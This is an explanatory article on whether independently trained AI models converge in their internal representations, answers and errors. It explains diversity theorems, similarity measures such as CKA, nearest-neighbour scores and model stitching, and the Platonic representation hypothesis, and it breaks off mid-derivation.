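# Convergence of representations and outputs across independently trained AI models

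## What is being compared, and why diversity matters

Different laboratories separately train large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have nonetheless found that these models resemble one another. They may arrange concepts internally in similar ways, give similar answers to open-ended questions and make the same mistakes. Convergence is an increase in this resemblance. Its extent matters to anyone who uses several models on one problem in the hope that they will approach it differently.

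Suppose a team of chemists wants to know why a new battery loses capacity after two hundred charges. For the same price, they can ask ten copies of one model or ten models from different laboratories. If the copies all name one mechanism and the different models propose six or seven, the different models are clearly the better choice. But if the different models also settle on that one mechanism, the chemists gain little from using them beyond variety in wording.

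### Copies, and models trained apart

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned.

Laboratories set the weights in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. In post-training, the laboratory turns the model into an assistant by supplying examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, or setting problems and grading the attempts (reinforcement learning). Developers still work on both stages. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to changes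 ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still give many answers to the same question because a program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives "corrosion" a probability of 80% and "cracking" 20%, those probabilities stay the same at T = 1, become about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and become about 67% and 33% at T = 2. Since every later token depends on the text so far, one unlikely draw near the start can change the whole answer.

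Copies are runs of one model with identical weights. They differ only through random sampling and the text each receives. Independently trained models have weights from separate training runs at different laboratories, though their data and methods may overlap. Product names don't reliably show whether two systems are copies. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights, so a team with five instances of each would be ten copies with different safeguards.

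Experimenters make much the same distinction. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) uses four levels: one model with one set of instructions; one model with a different persona for each copy, such as an expert mathematician; different models with the same instructions; and different models with different personas. The number of model calls is the same at every level. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) runs its copies at a range of temperatures between 0.5 and 1, so that mixed teams do not win merely because the copies were more alike than they needed to be. It also sorts models by ability, which matters because a mixed team can beat copies simply by containing one better model. Its mixed teams cannot contain two models of the same vendor and generation, but they can include two generations from one vendor, which is a looser standard than using models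 from ten laboratories.

### What laboratories' models have in common

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that these models share. They all learn by predicting the next token, and they all use the Transformer, a network design in which each token's processing draws on the other tokens in view. Their training data also overlap heavily, with sources such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

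The rest of the recipe varies: the data mixture, the network's size and architecture, the post-training, and the tools the finished product can use, such as web search or code execution. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes both shared and private data. The model's more than ten trillion tokens of text include Common Crawl, which any laboratory can download. They also include pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, conversations from ChatGPT users who have not opted out, and work commissioned from outside professionals. Some of the data is synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote it, and these include earlier GPT models and unnamed third-party ones, so private data may still carry traces of another developer's model.

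It is hard to tell from outside how much two laboratories' training data overlap. Anthropic describes its data only in general terms, as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks the training summaries required by EU law, lists models from Google, Anthropic, Amazon and others for which its compilers could find no summary.

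Researchers who build teams of different models therefore tend to justify their choices by how the models were made. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of idea generation, combines DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 because the first is an open Chinese model, the second is a proprietary Western one, and the third was trained with "constitutional AI", a form of post-training that relies on a written list of principles. These differences are real, but only the models' output can show whether they lead to different ideas.

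### Four ways to be alike

Two models can resemble each other in their representations, the content of their answers, the wording of those answers, and their errors.

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes internally for an input. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In its example, the arrow for "dog" within one model points in nearly the same direction as the arrow for "pet", and well away from the one for "molasses". Researchers can't meaningfully compare the raw numbers across two models because each network has its own axes. Instead, they check whether both models arrange the same inputs in the same way, with "cat" close to "dog" and "jellyfish" far from either.

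Outputs can match in content without matching in wording, and vice versa. If one model's answer to the chemists is that the electrolyte slowly corrodes the cathode, and another's is that the liquid inside the cell is eating away at the positive terminal, the two answers give the same idea in different words. A third answer that replaces "cathode" with "anode" in the first differs from it by only one word but describes a different mechanism. Models with similar representations can still differ in content or wording. Two models might both place "electrolyte" close to "corrosion", even though post-training has led one to give a single cause and the other to list five.

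Models from different laboratories are easy to tell apart by their wording. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from five companies' 2024 chat models, and it identified the source of new answers with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. A classifier trained to distinguish five temperature settings of one model reached only 37.9%, again against 20% for guessing. Answers from different models to the same prompt also had fewer words in common than repeated answers from one model (0.50 against 0.66 on a standard overlap score). But distinctive wording is weak evidence of different ideas. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so much of the signal is in vocabulary. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, so some of the signal doesn't depend on the exact words. Even that part could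 come from habits of style, such as giving long, detailed explanations, which would survive translation.

Errors need separate treatment because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. On one set of four-option questions, models picking wrong options at random would match a third of the time. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, matched on 99.87%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The pair is an extreme case, but comparing the two models' answers would have revealed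 almost none of the questions that both got wrong.

### How diversity helps a group

One benefit of diversity is that errors cancel when a group pools its answers. For numerical guesses this is exact. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. In symbols, with guesses xᵢ, their mean m and the true value t:

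(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 have an average squared error of 250 and a variance of 25, so the group's error, meaning the squared error of the average guess, is 225. Guesses of 90 and 120 have the same average squared error, but they miss on opposite sides, so their variance is 225 and the group's error is only 25. In Page's own example, seven experts predicted the order of a 2005 American football draft. Their average error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so their pooled forecast had an error of 34.4, less than half the best single expert's error of 75.

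By this formula, more spread doesn't help if the members' average error rises just as much. Guesses of 40 and 170 have a variance of 4,225, but their average squared error is 4,250, so the group's squared error is again 25. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves similar decompositions for a wide range of machine-learning tasks and concludes that diversity should be traded off against the members' own accuracy rather than maximised.

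The classic result for votes is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which gave rise to the family of theorems surveyed in *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021). If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if nine voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the appeal of multi-model panels to Condorcet's theorem. The reasoning is that models from different providers, with different training data, should make different errors, so a majority vote should be robust.

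But Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries rarely meet the independence condition. Jurors who hear the same misleading testimony can all be misled by it, however carefully each one reasons. Similarly, models trained on the same web pages can all pick up the same errors from them.

The other benefit is coverage. A group that tries more approaches is more likely to find one that works. Suppose each of ten solvers has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time, but if they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still only 30%. The solvers don't need to pool their answers, because one success is enough if somebody can recognise it.

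*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) models coverage as a search. Each solver has a way of representing the problem and a rule for moving from one candidate solution to the next, and stops when the rule finds nothing better. If each solver starts where the last one stopped, the group gets stuck only where every member would. In the paper's simulation, solvers looked for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle, and each solver used three jumps of up to twelve places. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.5 out of 100, while groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.6. The best solvers had similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

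Hong and Page concluded from this that diversity "trumps ability", but the claim has not held up well. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the mathematical argument fundamentally flawed. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, reran the simulation and found that in nearly half the cases the random group's members together had all twelve possible jumps, so the group was simply trying everything. The simulation's random numbers also contain no pattern for an expert to exploit. When they added a pattern, the high-ability groups generally won, at least when groups were small. Reijula and Kuorikoski still think diversity probably helps groups solve problems, but the model does not justify sacrificing ability for diversity as a general rule.

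Shalizi stresses in *The Logic of Diversity* that each solver's attempt in this kind of search depends on the one before, so the search does not work by averaging. He also distinguishes it from the division of labour, in which specialists take different parts of a large project. The distinction matters for the chemists because ten copies need only different instructions to divide up a reading list.

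Philosophers of science usually define cognitive diversity by what it consists of. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) describes Kitcher's notion of it as a variety of theories or methods aimed at a common problem. Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community sometimes benefits from keeping this variety even when everyone could reasonably agree. What goes into AI models is partly secret, so a definition based on effects is easier to apply to them. A group of models is more cognitively diverse the more its members' errors cancel when someone pools their answers, and the more workable approaches its members cover between them. A group can show one of these effects strongly and the other weakly.

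### The argument for several laboratories, and its rival

The case for hiring ten laboratories' models instead of ten copies runs as follows.

1. Among groups of equal ability, diverse inquirers solve more problems than similar ones.
2. Copies of one model are strongly alike.
3. Separate training makes models differ in ways that matter for solving problems.
4. So models from several laboratories supply much more cognitive diversity than the same number of copies.

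The first premise specifies "equal ability" to avoid the dispute over Hong and Page. The second allows for the variety that sampling gives copies of a model. How much variety it gives is an empirical question, and the conclusion depends on the answer because "much more" is a claim about a difference. The argument depends most on the third premise. Kim and colleagues observe that variety in data, architecture and provider "is assumed to mitigate homogeneity", and that evidence for this assumption has been scarce. Models would satisfy the third premise if they made different mistakes or approached problems differently, but not if they differed only in vocabulary.

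The rival argument starts from what laboratories have in common.

1. Laboratories train their models on overlapping records of one world, by similar methods and for similar tasks.
2. The more tasks a model has to do well, the fewer ways of representing the world will serve, so capable models move toward the same representation.
3. Models that represent a problem alike tend to try the same approaches and fail at the same points.
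4. So models from several laboratories supply little more cognitive diversity than copies do, and the surplus shrinks as models improve.

The argument's second premise comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The third premise goes further than they did, and someone could accept their hypothesis but reject that premise. A more direct argument for the same conclusion relies only on outputs. The "Artificial Hivemind" study of 2025 reported strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts both within and across model families.

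Both sides can agree that some convergence is harmless. If ten models identify the electrolyte as the problem because it is the problem, their agreement does the chemists no harm. But if all ten learned the same mistake from the published literature on that electrolyte, a majority vote would confirm the mistake, and a longer list of suggestions might never include the real cause.

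## How similarity between internal representations is measured

To compare two models' representations, researchers give both models the same items, such as a thousand captions, and record the vector each model computes for each one. A model computes new vectors at each of a series of processing steps, called layers, so researchers must also choose which layers to compare. Developers of closed models such as Claude do not release these vectors, so most published evidence concerns models whose weights anyone can download.

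### Why the numbers can't be compared directly

Two models' vectors can't be compared number by number if one model's contain 1,024 numbers and the other's 4,096. Even when the lengths match, this comparison is of little use because the two networks' axes differ. Suppose a model with two-number vectors puts "dog" at (3, 1) and "cat" at (1, 2). Another model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with "dog" at (−1, 3) and "cat" at (−2, 1). No coordinate matches, yet the distance between the two words is √5 in both models. The weights of the next layer can undo the rotation, so the two networks could behave identically.

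Early work tried to match individual units between networks, where a unit is one position in a network's vector. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of one design on the same data from different random starting weights, and all four reached almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with its own across many images. Some units had nearly perfect matches, but for others in the same layer the highest correlation was only about 0.3. Part of the mismatch may come from networks dividing the same work among different numbers of units. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one unit is left without a partner even if both networks represent faces equally well.

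In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used an idea from neuroscience to avoid the matching problem. They measured how similar every pair of items is within each network and compared the two sets of similarities. Rotating a network's vectors doesn't change these similarities.

A similarity score could count two representations as equal if any reversible linear map turns one into the other, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others as well as rotations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score generally gives every representation the same result once the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are items. With 1,000 captions and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it could not be used to distinguish a good model from a random one.

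### CKA

The measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Its usual form has three steps.

1. For each model, take the dot product of every pair of items' vectors: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. With n items, this gives a table of n rows and n columns.
2. Centre each table by subtracting from every entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the mean of the whole table. Call the centred tables K and L.
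3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products, and divide by a term that makes identical tables score 1.

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either model's vectors or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it. The score depends on every pair of items, but the directions along which items vary most affect it most, so broad contrasts can mask fine ones.

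CKA's formula is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians had used since 1976. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA worked on neural networks where other measures failed. They trained ten networks of the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they then looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for older measures based on canonical correlation, which are wholly or partly insensitive to stretching.

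### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Huh and colleagues first tested for convergence with CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA was too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They relied instead on the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which measures only how far the models agree on each item's nearest neighbours.

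For each item i, list its k nearest items in model A and its k nearest in model B, leaving out i itself. Count the items that appear in both lists, divide by k, and average over all n items:

score = (1/n) × Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

In an invented example with six words and k = 2, model A groups the words by kind, while model B groups "tractor" with the farm animals.

| Word | Nearest two in model A | Nearest two in model B | Shared |
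|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, sheep | sheep, tractor | 1 |
| wolf | dog, sheep | dog, sheep | 2 |
| sheep | dog, wolf | dog, tractor | 1 |
| tractor | truck, bus | sheep, dog | 0 |
| truck | tractor, bus | bus, tractor | 2 |
| bus | truck, tractor | truck, tractor | 2 |

The lists share 8 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.67. The score doesn't depend on the order within a list or on anything beyond the k-th neighbour.

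Unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance, so a score of 0.67 needs to be compared with the score expected from chance alone. If model B chose its k neighbours at random from the other n − 1 items, each of model A's neighbours would be among them with probability k/(n − 1), which is also the expected score. For the six words, this is 2/5, or 0.4. The expected score falls quickly as the collection grows. With k = 10, it is about 0.01 for 1,024 items, the setting Huh and colleagues used to compare image and language models, and 0.00001 for a million items. Raising k increases the expected score. When k reaches n − 1, both lists contain all the other items, so the score is 1 even for unrelated models.

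### Local and global agreement

The nearest-neighbour score measures local similarity and CKA measures global similarity, so two models can score high on one and low on the other. As a simple example, suppose each model places six words on a line, so each vector is a single number. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two models' positions.

| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
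|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |

With k = 1, the neighbour score is a perfect 1, because "cat" and "dog", "car" and "truck", and "apple" and "pear" are nearest neighbours in both models. But the pairs are arranged differently, with animals far from fruit in model A and between fruit and vehicles in model B. CKA is 0.24, barely above the average of 0.2 for random pairings of these positions.

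The next two models agree on the large distances but not on the small ones.

| | cat | dog | wolf | car | truck | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Model D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

In models C and D, the animal words are far from the vehicle words, and CKA is 0.97. But no word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score is 0. For example, "cat" is closest to "dog" in model C and to "wolf" in model D. Only a CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee matching neighbours, because the distances in one model would then be proportional to those in the other.

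CKA also differs from neighbour overlap in that it depends on the sizes of distances, not just their order. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, therefore call CKA a cardinal measure and neighbour overlap an ordinal one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all of a model's distances can lower CKA without changing any neighbour list, provided the distances stay in the same order.

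In the example of the chemists with the failing battery, local agreement would mean that two models represent the same mechanisms as closely related to "corrosion". It would not show whether the models represent corrosion and cracking as rival explanations or as parts of one process.

### Stitching

CKA and the neighbour score compare geometry without asking whether a network can use it. Stitching tests this directly by joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the method from a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi. An input x passes through the first layers of network A, then through a joining map s, then through the remaining layers of network B:

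stitched output = B_end( s( A_front(x) ) )

The experimenter freezes both networks and trains only s, usually to get the right answers on some task. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of B on its own. A penalty near zero means that B's later layers perform about as well on A's vectors, once s has transformed them, as on the vectors from B's own earlier layers.

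The map that joins the two networks has to be simple, typically linear, because a more complex map could learn the task by itself. To check that the map wasn't doing this, Bansal and colleagues joined an untrained network to a trained one. Performance dropped substantially, especially when the networks were joined at later layers.

Stitching has some advantages over CKA. If someone added 1,000 random numbers to each of a model's vectors, CKA would fall, but a joining map could discard them. The stitching penalty is also easier to interpret because it is a loss in performance, such as three percentage points of accuracy, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 has no such clear meaning. Stitching can also show that A's vectors work in B even when B's don't work in A. The two methods can disagree sharply. For networks that differed only in their random initialization, Bansal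 and colleagues found penalties of at most 3%, while CKA was in some cases as low as 0.

But a successful stitch is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained for entirely different tasks on different types of data into image classifiers, and did the same with clustered random noise. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy in small networks even when they joined layers from very different depths. They suspect that the joining map finds vectors that happen to produce the right answers, rather than the vectors that the later layers normally receive.

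Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and build a second input that gives network A almost the same vector as the original. They train the joining map on these inputs, using B's responses to them as the target, and then test it on ordinary images. If B relies on cues that A's vectors leave out, it responds differently to the built inputs than to the originals, so the stitched network no longer agrees with B. This brings stitching closer to measuring whether the networks use the same information, which is what matters for diversity.

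### Why scores can come out too high

Long vectors and few items inflate CKA. Suppose two models' vectors are pure noise, with d random numbers for each of n items. CKA should be near 0, but it is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.5 for 1,024 items and 1,024 numbers per vector. This happens because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each model's similarity table shows every item as similar to itself and to almost nothing else, and the two tables match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analysed this effect and repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of image and language models, where d/n ran from 0.19 to 8. At those ratios, noise alone would score between about 0.16 and 0.89. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on d.

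Bangachev and colleagues doubt that the argument fully applies to real representations, which are not noise. They suggest that wider models may actually be more alike, because more dimensions let a model store different attributes in more nearly perpendicular directions, so the attributes interfere less with one another. If so, some of the rise in CKA with width reflects a real increase in similarity.

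Searching for the best-matching layers inflates any of these scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the maximum, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 possible pairs, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 1,024 would be more than three above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Since larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, the biases from depth and width can together look like convergence with scale.

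The similarity score also depends on which items are compared. In a small, varied collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very near. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that two models can then pick the same neighbour merely because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged a collection from 1,024 images to a million, the average similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in one vision model rose from 0.80 to 0.91. Closer candidates reveal finer differences between models. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model working from the caption picks the same make of car in any pose. A fixed k therefore becomes a stricter test as the collection grows. Near-duplicates make the test easier, because almost any model will pair them.

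Scores are also higher on familiar items. Bangachev and colleagues found more agreement on common English words than on rare ones. Scores from different collections of items therefore can't be compared directly, although the ranking of model pairs is steadier. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports a mean correlation of 0.76 between model pairs' scores on one collection of images and on another.

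### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for the effects of vector length and layer search by measuring how high a score gets when the two models are unrelated. The procedure works for any of the geometric measures.

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including any search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, so that its vector for "dog" might now stand for "truck". Use the same shuffle at every layer.
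3. Repeat the whole computation on the shuffled items, again including the search.
4. Do this many times (Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations) and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Rescale the original score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Shuffling the items keeps each model's geometry and destroys only the correspondence between the models. Any remaining similarity score must come from the length of the vectors, the number of items and the search over layers.

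The six words in the first example are few enough to work through every possible shuffle. Model A's lists split the words into two groups of three, so the score depends only on which of model B's vectors end up in the same group. The ten equally likely splits give 8, 8, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 shared places out of 12. The average is 4.8, which is the expected 0.4. Two of the ten splits reach 8, the number the models actually shared, so unrelated models would do this well a fifth of the time. The threshold is therefore 0.67 and the calibrated score is 0. Subtracting only the average chance level, a correction that Koepke and colleagues describe, would have given 0.44. The models may still have something in common, but six words are too few to show it.

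Applying this calibration to the published evidence removed most of the growth in CKA with model size, but the neighbour score still grew. Shi and colleagues dispute what the reduced growth in CKA means. The method also assumes that any two items can be swapped. If a collection contains several captions of each photograph, for example, the shuffles must keep those groups together.

Scoring higher than shuffled items is a weak test, since two models could pass it just by separating animals from vehicles. Scores are easier to interpret when they are also compared with a high reference score. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) makes two such comparisons for image models and language models trained separately. The agreement between an image model and a language model can exceed that of systems trained specifically to match images with text, but it is still far below the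 agreement between two image models or two language models.

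## The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, MIT researchers Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made the best-known claim about convergence. They wrote that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" (types of data, such as text or images) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

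Huh and colleagues compare representations by the similarities between items, not by the vectors themselves. They count two representations as the same if both give every pair of corresponding inputs the same similarity. If a text model and an image model had fully converged, the words "apple" and "orange" would be as similar in the text model as pictures of the two fruits are in the image model. They expect convergence to increase with the size of the models and with the amount and variety of their data and tasks. The end point would be a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, which is roughly a model of what happens in the world and which events tend to occur together.

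The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. The training data correspond to the shadows. Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add that this shared representation reflects reality. The addition matters because successful networks could also be alike for other reasons, such as having learned the same quirks of a popular dataset.

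### Three readings

Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community considers the hypothesis obvious and the other half considers it obviously wrong. Part of the disagreement may come from people interpreting the hypothesis differently.

A weak reading of the hypothesis is that capable models share some useful structure. For example, they place "wolf" near "dog" because this helps with almost any task involving animals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, finds support for recurring features and computational patterns across models, but less support for the claim that whole representations converge on one standard form.

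A middle reading of the hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as the more modest interpretation. For a language model, the source of the data is largely what people write, including their mistakes.

On a strong reading, the hypothesis is that models approach a single representation of reality whatever data they learn from. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the proposed end point, a joint distribution, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Huh and colleagues can reply that models converge to a representation *of* the joint distribution. But that settles only what the models represent, because many different sets of vectors can encode the same probabilities. The strong reading also needs a reason why models would learn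 the same set.

The readings have different consequences for a team that wants diverse models. Under the weak reading, models can still differ widely in their ideas and errors. Under the middle reading, they would share the errors of their common source, while under the strong one they would agree mostly because they are right. Huh and colleagues suggest that models may make fewer false statements as they scale, provided the training data are varied and complete enough. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, which fits the middle reading better than the strong one.

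### The evidence in 2024

Models trained on the same dataset could become more similar just by learning its peculiarities. As Quanta Magazine explains, convergence between models trained on different datasets is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis, and convergence between models trained on different types of data is better still. Huh and colleagues looked for both kinds of convergence.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. It measured competence by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score in the collection. It then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10, for each pair of models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, while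 the weak models varied widely.

However, sixty of the 78 models were small or medium-sized networks trained with one family of methods, many of them on synthetic images, and one network was untrained. Some of the difference between strong and weak models may therefore reflect whether they were trained on ordinary photographs. The experiment shows that competent vision models resembled one another more than incompetent ones did, but not that each new generation of competent models is more alike than the last.

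Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models. They gave 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The better a language model predicted web text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also agreed more with the language models. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, but it fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification alone.

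Even so, the score reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences. Short Wikipedia captions explain part of the gap. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports scores above 0.3 for images with cleaner and more descriptive captions, and about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

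The result also depended on how the researchers extracted the vectors. They averaged each caption's vectors over all its tokens. When they used only the vector for a caption's last token, they found no strong agreement.

Language models whose representations were more similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. A better model of the world could explain both. But the more capable models also tended to be larger, and size could have increased similarity and test scores separately.

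### Why models might converge

One of the three causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues propose is the number of tasks. A representation that works for ten tasks must also work for any five of them, so adding tasks can only reduce the number of workable representations. They treat each piece of training data as another such constraint, and predicting the next word on the whole internet imposes a great many.

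Adding tasks shrinks the set of workable representations, but those that remain need not resemble one another. If there are a million candidates and each new task eliminates half of those remaining, about a thousand are left after ten tasks. They could be nearly identical, or they could fall into two groups with little in common.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies a mathematical version of this problem. A transducer is an abstract machine that receives inputs, updates a hidden state and produces outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a machine with two hidden states alternates between 0 and 1. Another machine produces the same outputs with four states, but two are redundant, so it reduces to the smaller machine. Cifuentes proves that for some behaviours, even very simple ones, machines can behave identically without having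 closely matching structures. But if two linear machines, whose states are vectors, are as small as possible and behave almost identically, their structures must also be almost the same, provided the behaviour is simple enough for a finite machine. Shared behaviour is therefore not enough for representations to converge, and something must also push networks toward economical solutions.

Huh and colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity pushes models towards similar representations. Training often penalises large weights, and networks tend to find simple fits even without such a penalty. The suggestion is that this tendency grows with size, which would stop a huge model from using its extra capacity to build a needlessly complicated representation unlike any other model's. However, *Representation biases* (2025) raises the possibility that systems converge mainly on the easiest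 features, which dominate every system's vectors whether or not the system relies on them most. Two models could then score as similar even though they use different computations to solve hard problems.

The remaining cause is capacity. If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, and better training is more likely to find it. Two small models might fall short of this optimum in different ways, while two large ones would both reach it. This argument assumes a single optimum that different objectives share, or nearly share.

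*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that assumption for language models. It shows that perfect next-token prediction determines a model's vectors at best up to a reversible linear map, because the output weights can compensate for any stretching. Two language models could therefore make identical, perfect predictions but differ in which sentences have neighbouring vectors.

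Their experiments also show that size matters less than the 2024 trend suggested. On the original benchmark of Wikipedia images, a text model with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) had an average score of 0.184 with DINOv2 across three training runs, though a fourth run with a different setting reached only 0.121. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. The small model had learned to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same image. It had an advantage, because another AI model had looked at the images to write most of those descriptions. But a network of the same size that learned next-token prediction from the same texts scored only 0.111, which shows that the training objective can matter as much as a large increase in size.

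The three causes explain convergence better together than separately. Training on many tasks rules out poor representations, greater capacity lets models learn good ones, and a bias toward simplicity selects among those. None of the causes shows that the selected representation describes reality rather than the data the models share. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that it does.

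### The formal argument

The argument starts with an idealised world made up of a series of discrete events. Each kind of data records the events in its own form, such as pixels or words. Every event produces exactly one observation in each form, and no two events produce the same observation.

A contrastive learner then trains on pairs of observations. Some pairs are real, meaning that the two observations occurred close together in time. Others are random. The learner gives each observation a vector f and uses the dot product of two vectors to judge whether the pair is real. The best possible judgement is the logarithm of the odds that it is, which gives

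f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

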